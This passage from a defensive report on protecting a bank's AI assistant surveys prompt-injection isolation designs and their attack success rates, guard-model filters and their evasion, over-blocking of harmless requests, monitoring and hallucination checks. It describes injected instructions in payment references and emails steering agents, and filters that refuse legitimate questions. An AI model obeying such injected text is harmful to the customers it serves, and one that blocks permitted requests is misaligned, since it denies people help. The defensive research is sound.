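*Trident* (November 2026) describes a system that tries to recover some of these tasks by using three models: one plans, one reads untrusted text, and one writes the permissions for the task before any model reads that text. The planner can learn about the text only through answers chosen from a fixed list. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among eight carries three. If the planner receives *n* bits in total, including signals such as a refused action, an attacker can steer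 it into at most 2^*n* different courses of action, or eight for three yes-or-no answers.

The paper compares several designs with GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo and on ReplanInject, a new test where nearly every task depends on what the agent reads. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, has the model write its program before it reads the data. The attack figures assume the worst case, in which a user approves every permission request.

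| Design | AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | ReplanInject: tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject: attacks that succeeded | Cost per AgentDojo task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% | $0.012 |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% | $0.034 |
| FIDES | 25.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% | $0.025 |
| FIDES with user approvals | 50.5% | 3.1% | 36.6% | 6.5% | $0.026 |
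| Trident | 68.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% | $0.119 |

FIDES did much worse here than in Microsoft's own test, so such figures depend heavily on the model and the set-up. CaMeL's failures show why fixing a plan early leaves so many tasks unfinished. It completed only 116 of 1,215 ReplanInject runs, and in 574 others its rules blocked a harmless action because it depended on untrusted data.

The mathematical bound on Trident's planner matters less than it seems to. A typical ReplanInject run used at least 19 bits for answers about untrusted text, which would allow more than 500,000 courses of action. The paper attributes the good results to hiding the text, limiting permissions and asking the user. When users rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, no attack on ReplanInject succeeded. Without those rejections, most successful attacks came from tasks where the text decides what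 to do, because an attacker's request looks like another part of the task.

Newer models resist the older attacks better. Without any defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack, but 12.9% of the ReplanInject attacks succeeded. A perfect score on a well-known test is therefore weak evidence that a bank can do without isolation.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to the usual way of measuring lost usefulness, because in real products an agent without isolation has to ask a person before every action that matters. Under this rule, an ordinary agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini completed 24% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone. FIDES completed 50%, and the Microsoft team's improved version, Prudentia, completed 59%. Prudentia tells the planning model which rules apply, so that it can avoid actions that need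 approval. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user then approves the email once instead of ten actions.

This correction is fair, and people are also more likely to read requests when there are fewer of them. But vouching for a document shifts the risk to the reader, who may miss a line hidden among the ten jobs.

The invented bank can avoid much of this cost because its assistant has a narrow job. To resolve a double fee, the model needs only dates, amounts and payment types, so the software can leave out the free-text references. If Maria asks to see a reference, the software can display it without the model reading it. The bank needs a quarantined model only for requests such as the summary of her tenants' messages. At the AgentDojo prices above, if the bank ran every conversation through a system as expensive as Trident, it would pay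 about $11,900 a day instead of $1,200. Trident also took 34 seconds on average for a ReplanInject task with GPT-4.1, which is a long wait in a chat.

### Forbidden variables in credit models

Some information is off limits because of how it might be used in a decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, US lenders may not discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or, with some exceptions, age. They also may not penalise applicants for receiving public assistance or for using their rights under consumer credit law. The obvious response is to keep these variables out of the model that scores applicants.

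Removing a forbidden variable, such as group membership, from a model's inputs may not remove its effect. Suppose a model approves every applicant who lives in a certain area, and 80% of group A and 20% of group B live there. The model approves 80% of applicants from A and 20% from B, even though group membership is not one of its inputs. The area acts as a proxy, a permitted variable that carries information about a forbidden one. Removing the area too may not help if an applicant's employer or school reveals much the same information. Insurers face the same problem when they set prices by postcode.

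A tester can measure how much the inputs reveal by trying to guess each applicant's group from them. In this example, guessing A for residents of the approved area and B for everyone else is right for 1,600 of the 2,000 applicants, or 80%, compared with 50% by chance.

The gap in approval rates alone does not show whether the model is unfair. If 90% of applicants in each area would repay, area does not help predict risk, and the model rejects 900 people who would have repaid, 720 of them from group B. If residents of the approved area repay more often, the lender has a business reason for the gap. It can then check whether another measure, such as payment history, predicts repayment equally well and produces a smaller gap.

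For decades, US regulators could hold a lender liable for such a gap even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes this disparate-impact liability as a ban on policies that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ended it under the Act in a rule of 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removes the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Act, and states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including deliberately using an area as a stand-in for race.

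The change is still contested. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the CFPB had never taken this position in nearly fifty years, and that most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change. Two civil-society groups sued to overturn it on 29 October 2026, the second such suit according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. States can also keep their own rules. New Jersey has a new disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, according to Romero (2026), *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

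Lenders therefore have to decide whether to give their testers access to the forbidden variable while withholding it from the model. Testers need to know who belongs to which group to calculate each group's approval rate, such as 80% for one and 20% for another. A state regulator or a court may also compare these rates, even if the lender never does. Regulation B generally restricts the collection of such data but allows it for self-testing, and mortgage lenders already have to collect some of it.

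One objection to testing models with data on race is that the data can leak or end up in the model. Lenders that lack the data often estimate race from names and addresses, and the estimates are sometimes wrong. Test results can also become evidence in a lawsuit. The mortgage bankers object more fundamentally that New Jersey's rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. If testers compare two models and choose the one with the smaller gap between racial groups, race has influenced the choice, even though neither model used it.

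That objection is about what a lender does with a result, and it is a weaker reason not to measure. A lender can keep the group data in a separate database, let testers report only overall rates, and have lawyers review any change that follows. Without the measurement, the lender would not learn that its area rule turns away 720 reliable borrowers from one group.

The hypothetical assistant grants refunds, and a customer's name can suggest their ethnicity, which could bias its decisions. Masking names removes that clue, but an address or writing style may still provide one.

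### Limits on training data

The restrictions so far apply to a model that has already been trained. Developers can also limit what a model learns by removing material from its training data, such as guides to breaking into computers.

Removing hacking guides from the training data may not remove a model's ability to hack, because hacking also draws on general skills the maker wants to keep, such as reading code and finding errors in it. Removal should work better for facts that a model cannot infer from other material. Even then, the model can get those facts from retrieved documents or a user's message.

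A bank that buys its model has no say in any of this, but it does control the data it uses for fine-tuning and should keep customer records out of it. Models can reproduce passages from their training data, so a record used in fine-tuning could appear in any customer's session, bypassing the database's access checks.

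## Filtering requests and answers

Deployers filter customers' messages and the model's answers in addition to limiting what the model may see. Even with those limits, a customer can send threats, and a model that sees only the right records can recommend a fund. Some filters finish in a fraction of a millisecond and others take several seconds, so a deployer has to decide which rules justify the wait.

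### Why both requests and answers need a check

An input filter checks a complete message and can block it before the model does anything, including making tool calls. However, it cannot catch a forbidden answer to an acceptable question.

An output filter can also catch problems whose cause never appears in the customer's message, such as an instruction hidden in a payment reference. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters that Uber puts around its customer-facing assistants. According to the paper, the check on the final answer may block a bad answer caused by a hidden instruction, even though it was not designed to detect such instructions. It does not inspect the steps between the customer's message and that answer.

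Filtering both requests and answers adds two delays. At Uber, the assistant does not start until the input filter approves the request, and the customer sees nothing until the output filter approves the answer. Uber's team therefore wanted nine out of ten checks to finish within a tenth of a second.

### Word lists and patterns

Rules-based filters search for words on a list, or for text in a fixed format such as a card number. Staff can see exactly why such a filter blocked something.

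Broyde and Joshi of Google Cloud tested how well filters detect personal details in *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026). They took 832 medical queries that contained a name, a date, a record number or some other identifier, and paired each with a query of similar length on the same subject that contained none. A set of patterns missed about 24 of the queries with identifiers and wrongly flagged one of the others, taking 0.05 milliseconds per query. The language model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made about six mistakes across all 1,664 queries, but took just over a second for each.

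Patterns work well for identifiers, which have a regular form, but not for rules about meaning. A filter that blocks the word "invest" would stop the question "What does your investment fund charge?" but allow the advice "Put your savings into gold." Virgin Money's chatbot made a similar mistake when it rejected a question because it contained the bank's own name. Besides card numbers, the invented bank could use patterns to catch common insults and links to websites it does not own. Patterns cost almost nothing to run, but someone has to keep the lists up to date.

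### Small classifiers

A classifier gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to break a rule. The deployer chooses the score at which the filter blocks a text. The simplest kind of classifier learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each word, with more weight for words that are more common in rule-breaking texts, and adds up the weights of the words in a new text. A more capable kind converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and learns which lists come from harmful texts. Such classifiers have millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with billions in a typical guard model, and can run on the deployer's own server.

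Broyde and Joshi tested a word-based classifier, two meaning-based classifiers and Gemini on 3,600 medical requests, half of them unethical. The word-based classifier was right 77% of the time, the better meaning-based one 88%, and Gemini 94%. They then built a similar set that avoided giveaway words such as "fake", "bypass" and "safely". Accuracy fell to 68%, 80% and 89%, which suggests that the classifiers had partly been recognising vocabulary instead of intent.

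At that stage, only a simple final step of the meaning-based classifiers had been trained for the task. Training the whole classifier greatly improved accuracy in a test on 500 pairs of texts, which a language model wrote for a fictional health company with four rules: reveal no patient details, give no diagnosis or prescription, use simple language and don't disparage the clinic. One text in each pair obeyed all four rules and the other broke exactly one. Full training raised the larger classifier's accuracy from 87% to 98.9%, compared with 99.2% for Gemini. The classifier took 39 ms per text, while Gemini took 569 ms. A classifier about a fifteenth of the size reached 94.4% and took 5 ms.

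Conversations with real customers would be harder to judge than the test texts. The same language model generated the training and test texts, clinical experts did not review them all, and no text broke two rules at once. Most of the classifier's remaining errors involved the rule requiring simple language, which depends on style. The classifier caught 93% to 95% of violations of that rule, while Gemini caught nearly 99%.

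A trained classifier needs labelled examples for each rule, and must be retrained when a rule changes. Uber's team found that its classifier did well on assistants represented in the training data and worse on others. A bank could still train one for a stable rule with plenty of examples, such as a ban on abuse.

### Guard models that read a policy

A guard model can apply a rule it wasn't trained on. Software puts the written policy and the text to be checked in one prompt, and the model outputs whether the text complies. Meta's Llama Guard introduced the basic approach in 2023 with a language model trained on a list of harm categories. The same year, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails let developers script their own conversational rules. Newer guard models accept a different policy with each request, so a bank could change its refund rule by editing a paragraph of the policy.

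Pal and colleagues compared this design with three others. The first looked up stored examples similar to the message and copied their label. It was the fastest, but it handled unfamiliar wording poorly and needed a separate collection of examples for each assistant. The second was the trained classifier. The third used the lookup for easy cases and a guard model for the rest. It was accurate, but the team had to maintain two systems. They chose the guard model alone because one model could serve every assistant, each with its own policy.

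They also tested what the policy should contain, using messages for four imaginary assistants that handled office work, team chat, banking and travel. Some messages were attacks, and others were off-topic, including requests meant for another assistant, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking assistant.

| What the guard model received | Attacks caught | Off-topic messages caught | Acceptable messages blocked |
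|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the assistant | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| A list of what is allowed | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| The same list, revised after studying its errors | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| A list of what is forbidden | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| The revised list and the forbidden list | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

A list of forbidden things did badly on off-topic messages because nobody can list every subject a bank assistant should avoid. A list of allowed things excludes all those subjects without naming them. However, the comparison is somewhat biased towards the allowed list, because the team used that list to decide which messages counted as acceptable. Using both lists caught the most unacceptable messages, but it more than doubled the share of acceptable messages that the filter blocked.

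The invented bank would probably still need both. Its allowed list would include "explaining how funds work", and its policy would have to explicitly forbid "saying which fund suits a customer" because the two are so similar. Pal and colleagues recommend finding such overlaps and settling each one in advance, because conflicting entries make the verdict less certain.

The guard model blocked outright 92% of messages that combined an allowed request with a forbidden one. If Maria asks about her double fee and then which fund to buy, a filter like this would reject the whole message. The bank could instead let the assistant handle the fee and pass the fund question to staff.

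### Whether written reasoning helps

Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Reviewers can check this reasoning, but writing it delays the verdict because the model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model, trained at the bank Capital One, that decides for each policy whether to reason about it. The model checks only requests. Without reasoning, it took 2.6 seconds per request and scored an F1 of 86.6 on policies absent from its training. Reasoning about every policy took 11.6 seconds and raised the score to 88.2. Letting the model choose gave the same score in 7.5 seconds.

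Reasoning helped most in cases where three other models tended to disagree, but it also introduced errors. Late in training, when the model chose to reason, doing so corrected about 23% of the verdicts and made about 17% wrong. When OpenAI's safeguard model, which also reads a policy at run time, went from little reasoning to a lot, its average F1 fell from 90.5 to 82.0 and its time per request rose from 8 to 63 seconds. Gemma 4, a general model not specially trained as a filter, took 3.9 seconds and scored 88.8 on the unseen policies, slightly above AdaGuard's best score.

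A model can also do some of its reasoning without writing it down. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, started with a guard model that wrote out its steps, then replaced those in stages with six internal steps. In each internal step, the model feeds its intermediate numbers back into itself. The time per check fell from 4.4 seconds to 0.34, while F1 stayed at about 83.8. On the same chip, Llama Guard 3 took 0.11 seconds and had an F1 of 75.6.

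Omitting the written reasoning makes the filter faster, but a compliance officer can no longer read why it blocked an answer, and Sai and colleagues warn that biases inherited from the training data may be harder to spot. Written reasoning is useful for reviewing disputed cases afterwards, when nobody is waiting. For most rules in a live chat, a gain of one or two points of F1 doesn't justify an extra five to nine seconds of waiting.

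### Probes inside the main model

A language model calculates thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the conversation is becoming harmful. The probe adds little computation because the main model has already calculated the activations.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) note in *Predict, Don't React* that a probe depends on the family and version of the model it reads, so replacing the main model means training a new probe. Chen (2026) adds in *COGNIT-Guard* that a probe cannot screen a message before the main model starts processing it, and cannot protect a model that a deployer can access only through a supplier's interface. Both papers promote rival designs that avoid these limits, but the limits follow from how probes work.

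The invented bank rents its model, so it has no access to the activations and cannot install a probe. The supplier can install one, and the bank could ask which rules any such probe enforces. The supplier's probe is unlikely to cover the bank's refund policy.

### Cascades

Most messages to a bank are plainly harmless, so checking every one with a slow model wastes time. In a cascade, a fast classifier handles the clear cases and sends only the doubtful ones to the slower model.

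Two filters can miss more violations together than either misses alone, depending on how one hands texts to the other. Broyde and Joshi paired their 39 ms classifier with Gemini on the 1,000 texts for the fictional health company. Alone, the classifier missed 9 of the 500 violations and Gemini missed 7, with no overlap. Broyde and Joshi first tried passing every text that the classifier scored below 0.5 and sending the rest to Gemini. This combination missed 16 violations. The classifier's 9 misses scored below 0.5, so they were never sent to Gemini, and Gemini overruled the classifier on the 7 violations it had missed when working alone.

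Using two cut-off scores fixed this. The classifier passed texts with very low scores, blocked those with very high scores and sent the rest to Gemini. Depending on the cut-offs, the cascade missed 3 to 6 violations, blocked no acceptable text and sent 1.9% to 6.2% of the texts to Gemini. At the measured speeds, the average wait would be about 50 to 75 ms, though anyone whose message went to Gemini would wait about 0.6 seconds.

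Half the texts in this simulation broke a rule, compared with 0.5% at the invented bank, so most of the messages sent to the bank's judge would be acceptable. The classifier sent Gemini 0.6% to 3.6% of the acceptable texts. At those rates, the bank's judge would receive about 600 to 3,600 acceptable conversations a day.

A cascade saves time only if its first stage is much faster than its second. Chen built one for questions about Chinese law, with a word-based classifier on an ordinary processor and a larger model on a specialised chip. The first stage settled 95% of the questions but took 39 ms, while the larger model took only 22 ms. Sending everything straight to the larger model would probably have been quicker, although the cascade leaves the expensive chip free for other work.

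### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Chat assistants usually show an answer as the model writes it. If a filter needs the whole answer, the deployer must either hold back all of the text or show it before the check is complete. The timings in Kavumba and colleagues' paper imply about 10 ms per token for a small Llama 3 model and 100 ms for a large one, so holding back a 150-token answer would keep the user waiting about 1.5 seconds with the small model and 15 seconds with the large one.

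Streaming filters check the answer after every token. Most text-based ones flag an answer only once it has broken a rule. Suppose an assistant that must not recommend funds begins, "Given your age, the fund that would suit you best is". A filter of this kind might not flag the answer until the fund's name appears, and by then the customer has read it.

StreamGuard, a filter by Kavumba and colleagues, tries to predict how harmful an unfinished answer will be once it is complete. To create its training data, they took the beginnings of many answers and had four language models each write four continuations of every beginning. A separate guard model scored each completed answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), and the average of the 16 scores became the target for that beginning. If 12 answers scored 1 and 4 scored 0, the target would be 0.75. StreamGuard learned to predict this number from the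 beginning alone, so it doesn't need continuations when in use. It stops an answer after two unsafe predictions in a row.

Averaging over possible endings keeps the score low for openings such as "The" and "This", since most answers that begin that way are harmless. If the training data had instead labelled every beginning of a harmful answer as harmful, the filter would have learned to flag those openings.

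The main test used 813 harmful answers in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm began. It compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a filter designed to detect the point of violation. The versions of both filters in the table have about 8 billion parameters.

| Result | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the end of the harmful sentence | 92.6% | 89.9% |
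| Stopped later | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Never stopped | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| Harmless lookalikes wrongly stopped (separate test) | 4.5% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard missed about 40 of the answers and its rival about 64. Even when an answer in the first row was stopped "on time", the customer may have read nearly all of the harmful sentence. Training on the highest of the 16 scores, instead of the average, made the filter more cautious. It stopped 95.1% of the harmful answers by the end of the sentence but also wrongly stopped 6.8% of the harmless lookalikes.

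Each decision took between 2.4 and 9.5 ms, depending on the filter, so even with the small Llama model the decision was ready before the next token appeared. Accuracy is still slightly lower than with filters that read the finished answer. Across six other test sets, StreamGuard had an average F1 of 81.9, compared with 83.6 for the best of those filters.

A bank would have to retrain a filter like StreamGuard, which was trained on general harms and not on investment advice. A simpler option is to hold each sentence until a filter has passed it, so the customer waits for one sentence at a time and never sees those the filter blocks. Some checks still need the full answer, such as whether a required warning appears at the end. Checks for factual errors may also need more context than one sentence.

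### Comparing speed and accuracy

*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes Roblox Guard, which the gaming platform Roblox trained on nearly 400,000 examples. The table compares it with models from the other papers that focus on production use.

| Paper | Filter | Time per check | Accuracy | What the accuracy test measured |
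|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Uber's choice | 95 ms (median) | Passed 99–100% of benign requests and 15% of attacks | Requests to one Uber assistant |
| Pal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model | 81 ms (median) | Passed 49–67% of benign requests and 11% of attacks | The same |
| Pal and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 ms (median) | Passed 96–99% of benign requests and 7% of attacks | The same |
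| Nandwana and colleagues | Roblox Guard | 870 ms (average of ten runs) | F1 of 80 | Answers judged under Roblox's own policies |
| Kazemi Rad and colleagues | AdaGuard without reasoning | 2.6 s (average) | F1 of 87 | Requests judged under unseen policies |
| Kazemi Rad and colleagues | AdaGuard choosing when to reason | 7.5 s (average) | F1 of 88 | The same |

The comparison is fair within Uber's test. The smaller model stopped more attacks than the one Uber chose, but it blocked between a third and half of the benign requests, which would make an assistant nearly useless. Uber's model is fast for its size because it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Qwen3-VL-30B let through half as many attacks as Uber's model, and Uber rejected it mainly because it was 55 ms slower. A bank whose customers already wait a second or two for an answer could reasonably choose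 Qwen3-VL-30B instead.

Comparisons between papers are much less reliable. Llama Guard 3 took 111 ms per check in Sai and colleagues' test and 830 ms in Kazemi Rad and colleagues', because the tests used different chips, prompts and software. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between Uber's filter and Roblox's.

The filters also require different amounts of computation. Uber's filter outputs a single token, either allow or block. About 93% of its input is a fixed set of instructions, which the software can process once and reuse. Roblox measured a check with 770 tokens of input and 20 of output. AdaGuard outputs a separate verdict for each policy in a list, which takes 116 tokens even without reasoning.

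A median can also hide slow checks. In a separate load test on one chip, Uber's filter had a median below 26 ms, but at 30 requests a second the slowest 1% of checks took more than 100 ms. A bank should also ask how long the slowest 1% take, because at 100,000 conversations a day they would affect at least 1,000 customers.

The accuracy figures also measure different things. F1 depends on how many violations a test set contains, and none of these tests resembles a bank's traffic, where violations are rare. Uber reports that in production, with its own policies and customers, its filter wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of acceptable interactions and passes fewer than 2% of those it should block. The filter also rejects any prompt above a length limit, which affected 2.1% of production traffic. A customer with a long complaint would also see this as a false positive.

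### Unfamiliar policies, languages and media

Roblox, like Bloomberg's team, found that most general guard models did badly on its own rules. The rules cover 25 categories, including asking for donations and directing users to other platforms. On a test set that three policy experts labelled, Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 3.5, WildGuard 15.1, GPT-4o 66.3 and Roblox Guard 79.6.

One experiment by Nandwana and colleagues weakens their claim that their model adapts to unfamiliar policies. When they left out the training examples that language models had written, largely from Roblox's policies, the model's score fell to 20.3. Much of its success on Roblox's policies therefore came from training on them. AdaGuard's results on unseen policies are more encouraging, although the same automated process wrote both the training and test policies.

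These papers offer little guidance on other languages. Sai and colleagues leave multilingual messages to future work, and Chen's test consists of Chinese questions with no English version for comparison. A bank therefore cannot use a filter's English score to predict how the filter will treat customers who write in Polish or Tamil. The bank needs a translated test set, checked by fluent speakers, for each language it serves.

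Customers may also send photographs, voice messages and video. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general models and eight dedicated filters on nearly 184,000 samples in these formats. In one part of the test, they caught on average 86% of harmful material in text, 90% in audio and 89% in images, but only 42% in video. They also caught only 39% of cases in which a sentence and a picture were each harmless alone but harmful together.

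Models also made more mistakes on subjects with unclear boundaries. Four of the best models were right about 90% of the time on clear categories such as illegal activity and fraud, but only 73% of the time on unlicensed professional advice, the category closest to the invented bank's rule on investment advice.

### Blocking harmless requests

Over-blocking often occurs when a harmless message shares words with harmful ones. Chen collected legal questions that mention crimes, such as whether a certain kind of online post is illegal. The larger model in the cascade flagged 85 of 238 legitimate questions (36%) before it was trained on similar examples, and only one afterward. Bank customers ask comparable questions, such as "How do fraudsters get into people's accounts?", and a customer who asks that may be the target of a fraud in progress and need help quickly.

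The special training also lowered the model's accuracy on a broader safety test from 60% to 57%. Mixing general examples back into the training raised it to about 64%. A bank that adapts a filter to its own subject should therefore retest it on insults, threats and other general harms.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same weakness in other media. They paired harmless pictures with harmless instructions whose wording resembled known attacks. On average, the models flagged 46% of these pairs, with results ranging from 2% to 89%. They also replaced the content of some requests with blank images or silence. One model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, had one of the higher scores for catching harmful requests, partly because it flagged almost everything, including nearly every blank image.

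Training a model to filter harmful content can also make it block more harmless content. Wang and colleagues trained a general model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, on unsafe and harmless examples. Its score for catching attacks rose 21 points on a 100-point scale, but its score for leaving harmless material alone fell 12 points. A seller's figure for how much harmful content a filter catches is therefore incomplete without the share of ordinary messages the filter wrongly blocks, preferably measured on the buyer's own conversations.

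### What filters leave to other controls

Determined attackers still get past every kind of filter. Filter developers generally accept this and recommend combining filters with other defences. Pal and colleagues describe Uber's filter as one layer among several, and their results do not cover attacks spread over many messages, hidden instructions in retrieved text or unauthorised tool calls. Sai and colleagues likewise advise against replacing human oversight with their filter. Adding a second filter helps little if it misses the same attacks as the first, which may happen when two guard models are trained on the same public data.

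Monitoring helps a deployer find what the filters missed. Uber records every decision and the policy version behind it. A stronger model judges production examples without seeing the filter's decision. People then review the disagreements and a sample of the agreements, because both models can make the same mistake. When the team learns of a new attack on one assistant, it adds the pattern to a central list that protects all the assistants.

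The remaining defence is to limit what an attacker can gain. If someone gets past both of the fictional bank's filters, the payment software can still block a $5,000 refund to a stranger's account.

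## Checking facts and promises before an answer goes out

Harm and topic filters pass answers that are polite and on topic but wrong, because they check the wording and not the facts. To catch these errors, software has to compare each answer with the company's policy and records.

### The Air Canada case

The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada. According to the decision, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept requests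 after the trip.

Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and a return ticket for C$845.38, then applied for the reduction on 17 November. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Air Canada offered a C$200 coupon but did not refund the difference.

The airline mainly argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site, and that the terms of its tariff protected it. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called the first argument "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website. Rivers saw no reason for customers to check one part of the site against another. The tariff argument failed because Air Canada never produced the terms. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02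 with interest and fees.

Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked, so it is unclear whether the chatbot generated the wrong answer or staff wrote it in advance. In either case, comparing the answer with the page it linked to would have exposed the contradiction.

The invented bank could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose Maria Keller also has a sterling account there, and the bank charged her £30 in October for a payment that failed. The bank's policy allows one refund of this fee in any twelve months, and Maria already received one in June. The assistant drafts, "We will refund your £30 fee." A limit in the payment software could block the refund, but it wouldn't stop the message from promising her one.

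### Comparing each claim with its source

A grounding check compares a draft answer with the retrieved documents and records. Software splits the draft into claims, looks for passages about each one, and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or absent from the source. The draft answer to Maria claims that she paid a £30 fee and that the bank will refund it. Her transactions support the first claim. The policy and the June refund contradict the second only when read together, so a check against the policy alone may pass the draft.

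Researchers call unsupported or contradictory statements hallucinations. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes an audit of 19,390 assistant replies in simulated business tasks. Automatic judges found unsupported statements in 6.3% of the replies. The rate was 4.2% for support at an online bank, and ranged from 0.4% to 24% depending on the model.

Error rates may be higher with real customers. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research university KAIST and the Korean bank KakaoBank, reports a field test of a financial chatbot. Assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 answers for errors of any kind, including the use of outdated documents. Specialists examined 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed hallucinations in 224, which suggests that about 22% of all answers contained one. In 73 of the 224, the chatbot had invented a detail, and in 65 it had answered although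 the retrieved documents did not contain the answer. Only 22 were wrong numbers, so checking figures alone would have caught about a tenth of the hallucinations.

The grounding checks that need the least computing measure how similar an answer is to its source. The Association of Banks in Singapore recommends such a tool for applications that need extra accuracy. But these checks give similar scores to "We will refund your £30 fee" and "We will not refund your £30 fee", because the two sentences share a subject and nearly all their words.

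Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, set a combination of similarity-based scores to catch about 95% of hallucinations. The check wrongly flagged no sound answers when the errors were artificial, made by swapping answers between questions. But it wrongly flagged 88% of the sound answers in RAGTruth, a collection of real model answers that people had marked for errors. A seller's near-perfect result on swapped answers is therefore weak evidence of how a product will do with real ones.

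A language model that reads the source and judges the answer does better than a similarity check. On another set of realistic errors, GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 7% of sound answers but caught only 67% of hallucinations. Sinha estimated that a similarity check with the same catch rate would wrongly flag about 78% of sound answers.

Cho and colleagues tested larger models on 808 Korean financial dialogues, half of which ended in an error the team had inserted. GPT-5 caught 77.5% of the errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 79.5%, though both models have since been superseded. Within one family of models, larger versions were better at spotting wrong numbers but hardly better at spotting misused financial terms, so a bank's own specialists would have to write test cases for those.

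A specialised checker can be much smaller. *HalluGuard* (2025) describes a model with 4 billion parameters that, according to its developers, caught 77.7% of unsupported claims in RAGTruth and passed 90.7% of supported ones. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) describes a probe that works without access to the model that wrote the answer. A second language model reads the source, the question and the answer, and the probe uses that model's activations to estimate whether the source supports the answer. The second model doesn't generate any text, which saves time. The invented bank could run such a probe on its own server even though it rents its main model.

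When a check flags an answer, software can ask a model to repair it, but this doesn't fix errors that the check misses. In the experiment reported in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the detector missed 203 answers in which people had found hallucinations.

### Fixed wording and checked values

A bank can avoid many of these errors by not letting the model write the sensitive sentences. For rates, fees and legal notices, the model chooses from a list of approved templates, and ordinary software fills in the values from the bank's records. Maria's reply could come from this one:

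> We can't refund the [fee name] of [amount] from [date], because we refunded this fee on [earlier date] and can do so only once in twelve months.

The model cannot get the amount wrong because it never types it. It can still pick the wrong template, such as the one that promises a refund. The bank can prevent this by having its fee software decide whether Maria qualifies and offer the model only the matching template.

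Templates also help when a true statement would be illegal. *Agent and customer guardrails* (Lathia, 2026), a post from a company that sells AI customer service to financial firms, gives the example of a customer who asks why their account is blocked. The bank's public help page may explain that it sometimes restricts accounts while it checks for suspicious activity. If the assistant gives this as the reason for the customer's block, it could be "tipping off" a suspect, which is an offence in the UK. A grounding check would pass the answer because the help page supports it. A neutral template with legally approved wording avoids this problem.

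Templates sound stiff, and nobody can write one for every question. The bank can leave the rest of the reply to the model but require the important facts in a fixed format, known as structured output. For a refund question, the format might have these fields:

| Field | The model's draft | What ordinary code checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fee type | Failed payment | The type matches the transaction |
| Amount | £30 | The amount matches the transaction exactly |
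| Decision | Refund | The decision is "refund", "no refund" or "unsure", and agrees with the fee software |
| Policy document | Fees-12, version 4 | This version is in force and covers this fee and account |

Here the third check fails, and Maria never sees the draft. The format alone would not have stopped it, since "refund" is a permitted value. Code also has to confirm that the text of the reply agrees with the fields, or the model could fill in "no refund" and still write a promise of one. Code can remove that risk by building the sentence from the fields.

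*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a paper linked to the software company FlowX, describes a check that compares the values in an answer with the source, accepting exact or approximate matches, and redoes any arithmetic. Approximate matching is useful for names, but amounts of money should match exactly. Redoing the arithmetic is worthwhile even when people have worked carefully. The two fares in the Air Canada ruling add up to C$1,640.36, but the total in the ruling is C$1,630.36. The ruling's figure for the reduced fare to Toronto, with taxes and charges, is also C$10 too high. Together, the two errors left Moffatt with C$20 too little.

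### Turning a policy into logic

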